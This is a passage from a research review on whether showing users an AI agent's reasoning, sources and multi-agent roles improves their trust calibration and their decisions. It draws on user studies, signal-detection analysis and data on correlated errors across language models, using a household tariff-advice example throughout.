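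The same researchers published a larger experiment, *Effective use of open data portals for social good* (2026), with one agent and 223 Texas residents, who count as lay users. Participants were asked to answer three questions about public spending, such as which state agency spent the most in 2024. Some saw the agent's steps in plain language and could click for more detail. Some also had a catalogue of the underlying data tables.

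| Display | Representational fidelity, rated by users out of 7 | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and data catalogue | 4.46 | 51% |
| Chat, data catalogue and reasoning steps | 5.03 | 54% |
| Chat only | 5.39 | 62% |
| Chat and reasoning steps | 5.47 | 62% |

The steps significantly improved participants' ratings of the information but had no significant direct effect on their answers. Schelhorn and colleagues found an indirect effect through the ratings, because people who rated the information more highly also answered more questions correctly. But the experiment randomly assigned the displays, not the ratings, so some participants may have rated the information highly because the agent had already given them a clear, correct answer.

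The ratings are also closer to a measure of how well people felt they understood than a test of whether they did. In a separate check, the agent was right 80% of the time, so accepting its answers without question would usually have worked. Schelhorn and colleagues concede that the steps may only have reassured people. Still, the steps made the information seem clearer to people without technical training, which is a reasonable goal for a public website. An earlier version displayed database code, and civil servants who tried it thought it looked like an "expert tool".

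*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a larger gain in performance. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions that required assessing trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The result is encouraging, but the group was very small, and people can score better by following a good explanation without understanding it. To tell whether people understood the explanations or just followed them, researchers would have to include convincing explanations for wrong answers.

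### Finding the words "a month"

The calculating agent's log in the tariff run is plain step-by-step text, the format that worked best for the students. But the students had the original problem next to the reasoning, so they could notice when a number or premise didn't match it. If the household sees only the log, it has nothing to compare "the standing charge is 20 euros" with.

The crowd workers also had the picture and the description, and most still reported no error when a step was missing. The household would probably do worse with the log alone, especially since the advice offers a welcome saving and contains no "might" or "perhaps".

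A better display could put "20 euros a month" from the price sheet next to "20 euros" from the research agent's message. The omission would then be visible as a difference between two statements, which is more like the contradictions that 69% of participants reported. No one has tested this with the tariff or anything like it, so the improvement could be smaller than that figure suggests.

Giving the household access to all the sources could make matters worse. In the Texas experiment, people with the data catalogue gave lower ratings for representational fidelity, and those who used it most gave the lowest. They may have clicked on more tables because they were already confused, but some of those tables showed up to 1,000 rows. The household needs one line of the price sheet, with the amount and the period it covers.

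## Trust and reliance: does seeing the reasoning help users accept the right answers?

Whatever the household thinks of the display, it must decide whether to switch tariffs. The display helps only if it makes the household more likely to follow good advice than bad. Nearly all experiments on this question tested a single model or agent, so they show how people respond to one source of reasoning rather than several.

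### An attitude and a decision

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) quotes John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will achieve a person's goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The household is uncertain what the new tariff will cost, and it is vulnerable because it will lose money if the advice is wrong. If it could quickly confirm the yearly total, it wouldn't need to trust the advice.

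People can rely on a system more or less than they trust it. For example, a household that trusts the adviser may still not act on its advice because it wants to avoid the paperwork. Reliance also does not show whether a system is trustworthy. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites reviews that warn against concluding that a system deserves trust because people depend on it.

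Trust ratings also don't always reflect the quality of an explanation. Sharma and colleagues (cited by Palod and colleagues) found that users who saw one answer at a time rated answers with genuine and unfaithful explanations as equally trustworthy.

Calibrated trust requires more than matching a system's average performance. Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time, and a household accepts 60% of its advice at random. The household's trust looks calibrated on average, but it will accept right advice or reject wrong advice only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Accepting everything would raise that to 60%. To do better still, the household has to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Later research on appropriate reliance, such as that by Schemmer and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues build on, therefore measures responses to right and wrong advice separately.

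### More trust, worse decisions

Suppose a hundred households ask a tariff adviser whether to switch, and the advice is right for 60 of them. The company then displays the adviser's reasoning, and average trust rises from 4 to 5 out of 7.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 42 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Households that decide well | 66 | 60 |

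With the display, six more households accept right advice and twelve more accept wrong advice, so fewer households decide well overall. The company could still truthfully report that customers trust the adviser more and follow it more often.

If the advice were right for 90 of the hundred households and people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the display would raise the number of good decisions from 69 to 75. At those rates, the display helps users if the adviser is right more than 75% of the time and harms them if it is right less often. An experiment in which the AI is wrong half the time will therefore produce a less favourable result than one in which it is wrong a tenth of the time.

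Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates two things that the table mixes together: how well people tell right advice from wrong, and how ready they are to accept advice of either kind. It assumes that each piece of advice gives the reader an impression of being right, which is stronger on average for right advice but varies a lot. The reader accepts the advice if the impression is above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions for right and wrong advice, in standard deviations:

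d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is 0. If d′ is 1 and the threshold lies midway between the two averages, people judge 69% of the advice correctly. The threshold itself is

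c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

A negative c means that people lean towards accepting advice. In the example, the display lowers c from −0.14 to −0.68, so households become much more willing to accept it. The display also lowers d′ from 0.78 to 0.32, so they become worse at telling good advice from bad.

### Five displays of the same exam answers

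Palod and colleagues asked lay users who had graduated from high school to each judge DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants lost 25 cents of their bonus for each misjudgment, and most could not solve the problems themselves.

Palod and colleagues planned 25 participants for each of five displays: the three kinds of log, the answer alone, and one argument for the answer alongside one against it. They published the acceptance rates in the table below but did not calculate d′ or c from them.

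| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Raw log | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the log | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

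For the raw log, d′ is z(0.750) − z(0.540) = 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57. Another table in the paper has slightly different percentages, which give a d′ of 0.19 for the answer alone and 0.58 for the raw log, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw logs and justifications are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The table doesn't support this for raw logs. People who saw them accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and the same share of the wrong ones. They were more willing to accept answers, but also better at telling right from wrong. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since people who read it accepted more wrong answers than any other group, although even they accepted many more of the right ones.

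Palod and colleagues also state that logs and justifications increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer, at 47.3%. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants knowing too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation, which is a reason to think the explanations helped.

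With the two-sided display, d′ was almost as high as with the raw log, but the threshold was nearly the same as with the answer alone. People were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones without becoming more willing to accept an answer. This makes the two-sided display attractive where accepting a wrong answer does serious harm. If rejecting a right answer is just as harmful, the two displays are equally good, because both led to about 60% correct judgments.

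### How far to trust these differences

These estimates are rough because each display received only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. d′ was 0.41 higher with the raw log than with the answer alone. If the judgments are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.92, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 11% of the time. The true interval is probably wider, because each person made eight judgments. The results are some evidence, but not proof, that raw logs help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

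Palod and colleagues compared each display only with the two-sided one, so they never tested the raw log against the answer alone. In their regression, participants judged significantly fewer answers correctly with the answer alone than with both arguments (p = 0.032), and people who read only the favourable argument accepted significantly more wrong answers (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the 15 comparisons with the two-sided display. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the two-sided display than with the answer alone (interval −2.6 to 17.0). The raw log and the two-sided display did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how many wrong or right answers participants accepted.

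An earlier experiment offers some support for the two-sided display. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 80 lay crowd workers checked factual claims with explanations from a language model and relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Giving them reasons both for and against the claim reduced this overreliance.

### The logs that people found helpful

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants judged each answer and then reported whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They found 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful but only 56.5% of the raw logs, even though the arguments came from a different model and had no part in producing the answers.

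Participants' opinions of a raw log strongly predicted whether they accepted the answer. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Raw log | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

People who found a log helpful accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. People who found it unhelpful were much better at telling them apart, accepting 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Helpfulness was only a weak sign of a right answer, since 55% of the logs that people found helpful led to one (62 of 113), compared with 44% of the logs they found unhelpful (38 of 87).

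Participants rated the log after deciding about the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that a satisfying log stops people from using their judgment. It is still a warning for companies that choose displays by asking users which ones they find helpful, because the one-sided argument would have won easily by that measure.

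The benefit also depended on how much people knew. On problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged 47% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 59% with the raw log and 57% with both arguments. On problems where they knew the answer immediately, they did best with no explanation, judging 80% correctly, although there were few such judgments. The household is probably between these two groups, since it can follow the arithmetic but doesn't know the tariff.

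In a multi-agent system, some of the readers are models. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies signal detection to 14 models that judged other models' answers, without human users. Plausible explanations lowered the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected by about 13 percentage points. Judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect when the same answers came with a plausible explanation. Text written to persuade worked no better than a plain justification. A reviewing agent that reads the calculating agent's log may therefore be easier to convince than one that sees only the figures, and its approval gives the household another reason to believe the result.

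### A paradox that faded on revision

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported a bleaker result than Palod and colleagues did. They argued that fluent explanations increase users' confidence and reliance without reliably improving their decisions. All the participants were university students with a background in science or engineering, and each saw one model's predictions at a time.

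In the first of three experiments, 27 students attempted visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a 3 × 3 grid. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI's answer. They could change their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale of 5, hardly changed after they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Students therefore became slightly more confident after seeing the explanation, but no more accurate.

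In the other two experiments, separate groups of 20 students received different kinds of support. One experiment used visual puzzles again, and the other used reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI answered six of every ten questions correctly.

| Support | Puzzles solved | Trust, out of 5 | Law school questions solved | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 53.5% | not measured | 48.5% | not measured |
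| Prediction and model's explanation | 57.0% | 3.95 | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| Prediction and heatmap | 55.0% | 3.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | not tested | not tested | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| Prediction and probabilities | 60.5% | 4.54 | 47.0% | 4.00 |

Students who saw the model's explanations solved 72.5% of the law school questions, while the AI alone solved 60%. Compared with students who saw only the predictions, they followed the AI's correct predictions more often (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and found the right answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% compared with 27.5%). People and AI systems together rarely outperform the better of the two alone, so this result is hard to reconcile with the original title.

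Cohen and colleagues have since revised the paper and renamed it *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They no longer claim a general paradox, and they conclude that no kind of support was consistently best. In the puzzle experiment, students who read explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities, but the difference was not statistically significant in the revised analysis. The researchers acknowledge that they had not calculated beforehand how many participants they needed, so the groups may have been too small to detect an effect.

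The first version also claimed that ratings of trust and clarity predict performance poorly. In the puzzle experiment, the trust ratings and the scores were in the same order. In the law school experiment, the most trusted support was also the most effective, although students trusted the probabilities more than the expert's explanations and did worse with the probabilities. Ratings can be misleading, but these experiments are not good evidence that they usually are.

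Explanations helped with law school questions but not with puzzles, possibly for two reasons. A student can compare a written argument with a written question, but has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture to check it. The probabilities were also less useful for the law school questions, because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. The two experiments differed in both ways at once, so they cannot show which reason matters more. The tariff calculation is easy to follow in words, like the law school questions, but the household doesn't have the text to compare it with.

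For the law school questions, the paper also gives exactly the same test statistic for differences in accuracy as for differences in error correction. That is very unlikely for two different measures, so one of the results looks like a mistake. The gap between 72.5% and 48.5% is still large enough to take seriously, but with 20 students in each group, the study needs repeating.

### When the readers are practitioners

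The evidence is also mixed for people who know the subject, who might be expected to benefit more because they can challenge an explanation. This evidence comes from displays of a single AI's advice. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,855 diagnoses by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was in 73% of cases, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. At that rate, explanations would improve overall accuracy unless they lowered it by more than 17 percentage points when the AI was wrong.

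Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports a study in which trained clinicians were much harder to persuade than other participants when an explanation conflicted with their own judgment. Their diagnoses improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make clinicians' confidence better match whether they were right, which could help them decide whether to order another test.

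According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators screening entries to a social impact competition made better decisions when they saw a model's recommendations without explanations. Adding written reasons made them more likely to follow the recommendations and less likely to challenge wrong ones, but did not improve their decisions.

### Sources instead of reasons

A display can link to an answer's sources as well as explain the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with source links by giving lay users one model's answers to general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself,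 which fits Park and colleagues' finding that contradictions are easier to notice than omissions.

Without sources or explanations, participants agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and only 67.2% of right ones (d′ ≈ −0.33). This baseline was unusual because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the model's mistakes often matched what participants already believed. Sources therefore had more room to help than they would on questions where people have no opinion. But the tariff may be a similar case, since a household that hopes to save 160 euros is unlikely to question a calculation that shows that saving.

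*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed way of showing sources. Its interface breaks a model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. The missing "a month" would be an omission of this kind.

Twenty-six researchers each edited two texts written by the same model, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail, but neither their confidence in the finished text nor their reliance on the model changed significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues say participants kept relying on the model because they were short of time, the display was cluttered, and accepting its text spared them tiring work.

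This is a useful warning that doubt may not lead to action, but the study's measure of reliance, edit distance, was crude. It counts the characters a person must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's text into the final version, adjusted for length. A small distance counts as high reliance. Restoring the words "a month" in the tariff advice takes eight characters, counting the spaces, which is less than 1% of a 1,000-character reply, although it reverses the advice. A researcher who fixed the one serious error would therefore appear to have relied on the model almost completely. The experiment shows that PaperTrail did not make people rewrite more, but not whether they corrected the right things.

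Outside experiments, users usually don't visibly check the answers they get. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 exchanges from shared conversations between members of the public and single assistants such as ChatGPT. In 71.3% of them, the user carried on without questioning the answer. In the rest, the user asked for evidence or disputed something. About 32% of the answers referred to research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% included a written web address.

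In information-seeking conversations, users who received an answer with a visible reasoning log tended to dispute the answer rather than ask for evidence. They may have spotted something wrong in the log, or the models that display logs may attract more combative users. The data do not show which explanation is right or whether the disputes were justified. The study also did not count people who checked an answer in another window, so the true rate of checking is probably higher.

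### Progress reports in a car

Some displays are meant mainly to reassure people while they wait. Kirmayr and colleagues had 45 people use a single-agent voice assistant in a simulated car. Some tasks took many steps, such as finding a contact's address, planning the route and adding a charging stop. One version of the assistant stayed silent until it had finished, while the other announced its plan and intermediate results, for example that it had found the contact or planned a charging stop with a six-minute detour.

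Each person tried both versions, and on average they rated trust higher with the progress reports. The effect size was 0.38 (the average change in ratings divided by the standard deviation of those changes). If the changes are normally distributed, about 65% of people rated trust higher with the reports. The effect on perceived speed was much larger, at 1.01, and people also found the task slightly less demanding. The researchers didn't measure whether people noticed or rejected wrong results, so the experiment supports using progress reports to make waiting easier but doesn't show that they improve decisions.

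In interviews, participants wanted a lot of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable, but they wanted more again for unfamiliar or important tasks. This is sensible if people can find out how reliable an assistant is. A driver usually can, by seeing whether the car arrives at the right address.

### Learning from mistakes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, most of them with a single language model as the adviser. The first used 123 psychology students. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with the adviser and could then change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so they could make it always right, right half the time or always wrong.

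Participants adjusted their trust well when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. A model with a record of right answers persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of wrong answers persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed the consistently wrong model at least as often as the right one. They could question the wrong model for up to five minutes about each answer, and it gave its reasons in full, but this did not show them that it was always wrong.

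Trust also started high, and participants lost confidence in a bad adviser after seeing its mistakes more than they gained confidence in a good one. A display can add to that initial confidence at no cost to the company, but evidence of a mistake has to come from outside the conversation.

Jones and colleagues used a model that was trying to persuade people, which ordinary assistants are not supposed to do, and five conversations are few compared with months of use. But people also get less feedback in ordinary life than they did in the experiment. The household would get its first hint from next year's bill, and to learn anything from that bill it would have to work out what the old tariff would have cost.

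## When users can see several agents: roles, agreement and overload

A display of several agents can show users which agent contributed what and whether the agents agree, which a display of one model can't. The household might learn that a "research agent" found the price and a "reviewing agent" approved the result. Knowing this could help it decide what to check, or make checking seem unnecessary.

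### Five agents in four displays

Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026), in *Who Did What?*, tested four such displays on lay users with a working system of five agents. An orchestrator passed requests to agents that generated ideas, looked up facts, explained topics or analysed data, while a fifth agent handled small talk and error messages. The system used the small, open Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

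The researchers first designed ten faceless figures with props, such as a light bulb for ideas and a magnifying glass over a book for finding facts. To check that people could understand the figures, they asked online participants how well each one matched ten kinds of work. In 91 valid responses, six figures clearly conveyed the intended skill and the other four were ambiguous. For example, participants thought the figure for summarising, which holds several documents in one hand and a shorter one in the other, looked slightly more like an expert in improving texts than in summarising them.

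For the main experiment, Rapp and colleagues used the four figures with the clearest meanings. Each participant saw one of these displays:

| Display | What the user saw | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Brief text | The names of the agents involved, above one combined answer | 31 |
| Detailed text | The agents involved and the purpose of each, above one combined answer | 32 |
| Merged avatar | One figure with the symbols of all the agents involved, beside one combined answer | 28 |
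| Separate avatars | A figure for each agent, beside that agent's own part of the answer | 30 |

The 121 participants were online workers from the European Union. The researchers did not screen them for knowledge of AI. Each participant completed four tasks, such as deciding which of two features the makers of an environmental app should keep developing. They rated their trust in the system before and after, and rated the display and their workload afterwards.

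None of the 21 ratings differed significantly between the displays, and the lowest p-value was 0.108. Rapp and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For each rating, the results were 2 to 20 times more likely if the displays had no effect than if they had one. This is some evidence against large differences. But with about 30 people per display, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations between any two displays, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

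Trust hardly changed during use. On a five-point scale, participants ended about 0.2 points less sure that they could safely rely on the system and about 0.2 points more wary of it. Of the seven statements about the displays, participants agreed least with the statement that the display helped them judge how accurate the system was, giving an average answer of 2.76, where 1 is strong agreement and 3 is neutral.

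Every participant saw an explanation, so these results don't show that explanations are useless. To test that, the researchers would have needed a group that saw only the answers. They also didn't compare trust with correctness, which would have been difficult because the tasks had no single right answer. A display could make trust better calibrated without changing average trust, if people trusted right answers more and wrong ones less.

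### What users noticed

Rapp and colleagues also interviewed 20 participants, five for each display. Most who saw the brief text thought they were dealing with a single agent, and those who saw the merged avatar had a similar impression. The detailed text made some participants aware of several agents, but others ignored it. Separate avatars gave people the clearest sense of which agent had contributed what. One participant said the avatars would save them time when looking for fresh ideas, because the picture showed which part of the answer to read.

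The avatars may not explain all of the benefit, because the display with separate avatars also divided the answer into parts, while the other three gave one combined answer. A plain label such as "Data analysis" above each part might have worked just as well. The interviews are therefore better evidence for keeping the agents' contributions separate than for adding avatars.

In the tariff run, displaying each agent's contribution separately would show the household that the price came from the research agent and the total from the calculating agent. This would help the household decide where to look if it doubted the price, but the research agent's contribution would still read "standing charge 20 euros".

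### Job titles for agents

Some participants trusted an answer more because of an agent's title. One was more confident when the display mentioned an agent for factual information, and another saw a specialist's involvement as a sort of confirmation. Yet every specialist used the same small model. A title describes an agent's assignment, which may be useful to know, but it is not evidence that the agent does the job well.

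The agents in the recruitment system described in *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) have more distinct roles. A recruiter agent scores an applicant's suitability for a job and points out gaps, a mentor agent encourages the applicant and suggests improvements, and a moderator agent weighs the two views and gives the final recommendation. Four job seekers helped design the system. Another 20, all lay users, evaluated it in individual interviews and rated it significantly more trustworthy and fair than conventional hiring, and better at showing them what to do next.

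Conventional hiring is a weak baseline because companies rarely tell applicants why they were rejected. A single agent that gave the same advice might have scored just as well. The ratings also don't show whether the recruiter agent's scores matched real recruiters' decisions.

The recruiter and the mentor may disagree only because the designers gave them opposing roles. When the recruiter seems too harsh, the mentor is supposed to stress the applicant's strengths. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how uncertain the recommendation is. The design does respond to a complaint from one of the job seekers who helped with it, who had found ChatGPT "too positive most of the time". In *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?* (Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), 18 knowledge workers tried a tool that offered several agents' perspectives. They also wanted the tool to challenge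 them, but worried that such tools would lead them to talk less with colleagues.

Employees may care more about getting correct answers than about knowing which agent produced them. *Addressing trust requirements* (Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues, 2026) examined what would make people trust a system that answers questions about personnel rules. The study drew on earlier research, interviews with six employees of a global company and a workshop with five AI experts. It identified six factors: transparency, reliability, organisational safeguards, the security of outside suppliers, the origin of the model and the risk of bias. Reliability mattered most for whether people would adopt the system.

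Axetorn and colleagues then built a multi-agent prototype, and 9 of the 11 participants who evaluated it considered it ready for use in the field. The team tested the prototype against its own list of requirements, not against another system, so the approval doesn't show how much the visible features contributed. If reliability matters most to users, a display is useful mainly when it helps them judge reliability. Participants in Rapp and colleagues' study were least sure that the displays served this purpose.

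### Several voices with one opinion

When one model plays four roles, agreement between them is weaker evidence that an answer is true than agreement between four experts with different training and sources. It can still seem like a way to judge reliability. One participant who saw the separate avatars reasoned that "if all the angles check out", the answer is probably true.

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with lay users that varied the number of agents while keeping the arguments the same. The 93 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments came from a fixed script and kept the same order whether one agent presented them all or several took turns. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

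Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after the conversations. When the agents disagreed with them, participants moved an average of 0.51 points towards the view of three agents, but 0.16 points away from the view of a single agent. The same arguments were thus about 0.7 standard deviations more persuasive when they came from three agents rather than one. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some participants reacted by moving further away from the agents' position.

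The number of agents mattered for only one of the two topics. When the agents supported the participant's view, opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents and 0.13 with three, but the figure for one agent, 0.25, did not differ significantly from either. Age may also have affected the comparison, because the five-agent group was about seven years younger on average than the others, and Song and colleagues found that younger people were more open to the agents' influence.

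Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people take a group's opinion as evidence of what is true, from normative influence, where they agree in order to fit in. Song and colleagues found that larger groups of agents mainly increased normative pressure. A household reading a finished reply may feel less of that pressure than someone in a group chat with five named characters. But the household could still take the agents' agreement as evidence that the advice is right.

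*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) included questions of fact. Its 127 lay participants, from the UK and the US, each chatted with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant's view throughout. In a second group, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In a third group, the agents began with the same two-to-one split, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

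On factual statements, participants who faced three opponents changed their opinions fastest and most. In the middle rounds they were also 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations more confident than participants who faced one opponent. When the supporters changed sides one by one, participants' confidence rose later but ended almost 0.8 standard deviations higher than in the single-opponent group. Lee and Lee suggest that people experience such a gradual shift as growing evidence, even if the agents have no new information. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

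Lee and Lee attribute these effects to the pattern of agreement, regardless of content. Their experiment supports this less well than the one by Song and colleagues, because participants with three opponents presumably also read more arguments against their view. Lee and Lee also measured how far participants changed their opinions and how confident they became, but not whether they ended up closer to the truth. A fast change of opinion would have been good if the agents were right.

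Not everyone followed the group. Some participants took the agents' repetition as coordinated pressure and became more attached to their original view. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and took the lone opponent more seriously. These participants were right to consider whether the agents were independent, but they had to guess from how the agents talked.

### What unanimity is worth

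Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, all three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. The probability that a unanimous answer is right is therefore

0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5%

If the three agents share every error, they always agree, and their unanimous answer is right 80% of the time, the same as one agent's answer alone.

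To see what happens between these extremes, suppose that on a share s of the questions the agents in effect give one agent's answer three times, and on the rest they err independently. In this simple model, s is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. The probability that a unanimous answer is right becomes

[0.8s + 0.512(1 − s)] ÷ [s + 0.52(1 − s)]

| Correlation between errors (s) | How often the three agents agree | How often a unanimous answer is right |
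|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 95.2% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 86.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 triples the share of unanimous answers that are wrong, from 1.5% to 4.8%. The table also shows that as the correlation rises, the agents agree more often but their agreement becomes less informative. A company could therefore make its agents look more convincing by making them more alike.

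Agents can have correlated errors even if different companies built them and they never exchange a message, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions. Half the questions are easy and every agent gets them right. On the other half, each agent is right 60% of the time, and the agents err independently on each question. Each agent is then right 80% of the time overall. A unanimous answer is right 95% of the time overall but only 77% of the time on hard questions, and the user may not know which kind of question it is.

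In the tariff run, the agents' agreement is even weaker evidence. The calculating agent worked from the research agent's message, and the reviewing agent worked from the calculation, so the system read the price sheet only once. Adding two more calculating agents would produce three identical totals of 740 euros from the same shortened message. Adding two research agents would make more sense, because each would read the price sheet itself. The error would then go unnoticed only if all three dropped the words "a month". They might well do so if they used the same model and instructions, and they would also share any mistake in the price sheet.

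### How often models make the same mistakes

Several recent measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on two large sets of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and on a résumé-rating task. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models than between weaker ones, so a developer who picks the best models for a team of agents may get less independence than expected.

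Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any direct connection between the two.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports how 15 models answered multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Agreement should normally be stronger evidence on multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no questions, because agents that err independently would often choose different wrong options. These models' shared errors removed much of that advantage.

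A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. The comparison slightly favours the single model, since nobody can be sure which model is best until the answers are marked. A vote could still be better than a model picked at random. But someone who saw most of the models agree would have been wrong to treat their answers as independent opinions.

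Both studies tested models that answered separately, and neither involved human users. Agents that work together can also pass mistakes to each other, as in the tariff run, so their errors may be even more closely related.

Lee and Lee propose that displays should show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and when several agents repeat the same evidence. For the tariff, this could be a single line such as "All agents used the price reported by the research agent." The household would learn more from this line than from a row of ticks, and the system could show it without having detected that the price was wrong. Lee and Lee have not tested the idea on users.

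### How much of the agents' work to show

Showing every agent's role, sources and agreement with the others gives users a lot to take in. Pareek, Govers, Kollerup and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this information people want. Participants did information-finding and logical reasoning tasks using five multi-agent interfaces that combined different transparency features. The researchers observed how participants interpreted the displays and what they took as signs that a system was transparent or trustworthy.

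They call the preferred amount of visibility the "Goldilocks" level. It varied with the task, the interface and the person, including how much people knew about the task and how inclined they were to trust AI. Participants had to weigh the benefit of seeing more of the process against the effort of following it. This is a good reason to let users adjust the amount of detail, but the level they prefer may not be the one that helps them most. The students who compared reasoning formats also liked some that did little to help them find errors.

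The people who build multi-agent systems also disagree about what to show. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 early adopters, eight in technical roles and five in non-technical ones such as product manager or designer. One thought it was too early to show users how the agents work and wanted developers to have this information first. Another wanted both users and developers to have step-by-step records of the agents' communication. Two others cared more that users know what a system cannot do. A list of these limits could be much shorter than a trace. For the tariff adviser, it might include that the system doesn't ask about future consumption.

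*Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters of Multi-Agent Generative AI Tools* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same 13 interviews. The early adopters thought of the agents as teams, with roles such as assistant and reviewer. They also knew that errors spread from one agent to another and that agents can get stuck in unproductive loops. A non-expert who sees the same roles doesn't have that experience and may expect an AI reviewer to be as thorough as a human one.

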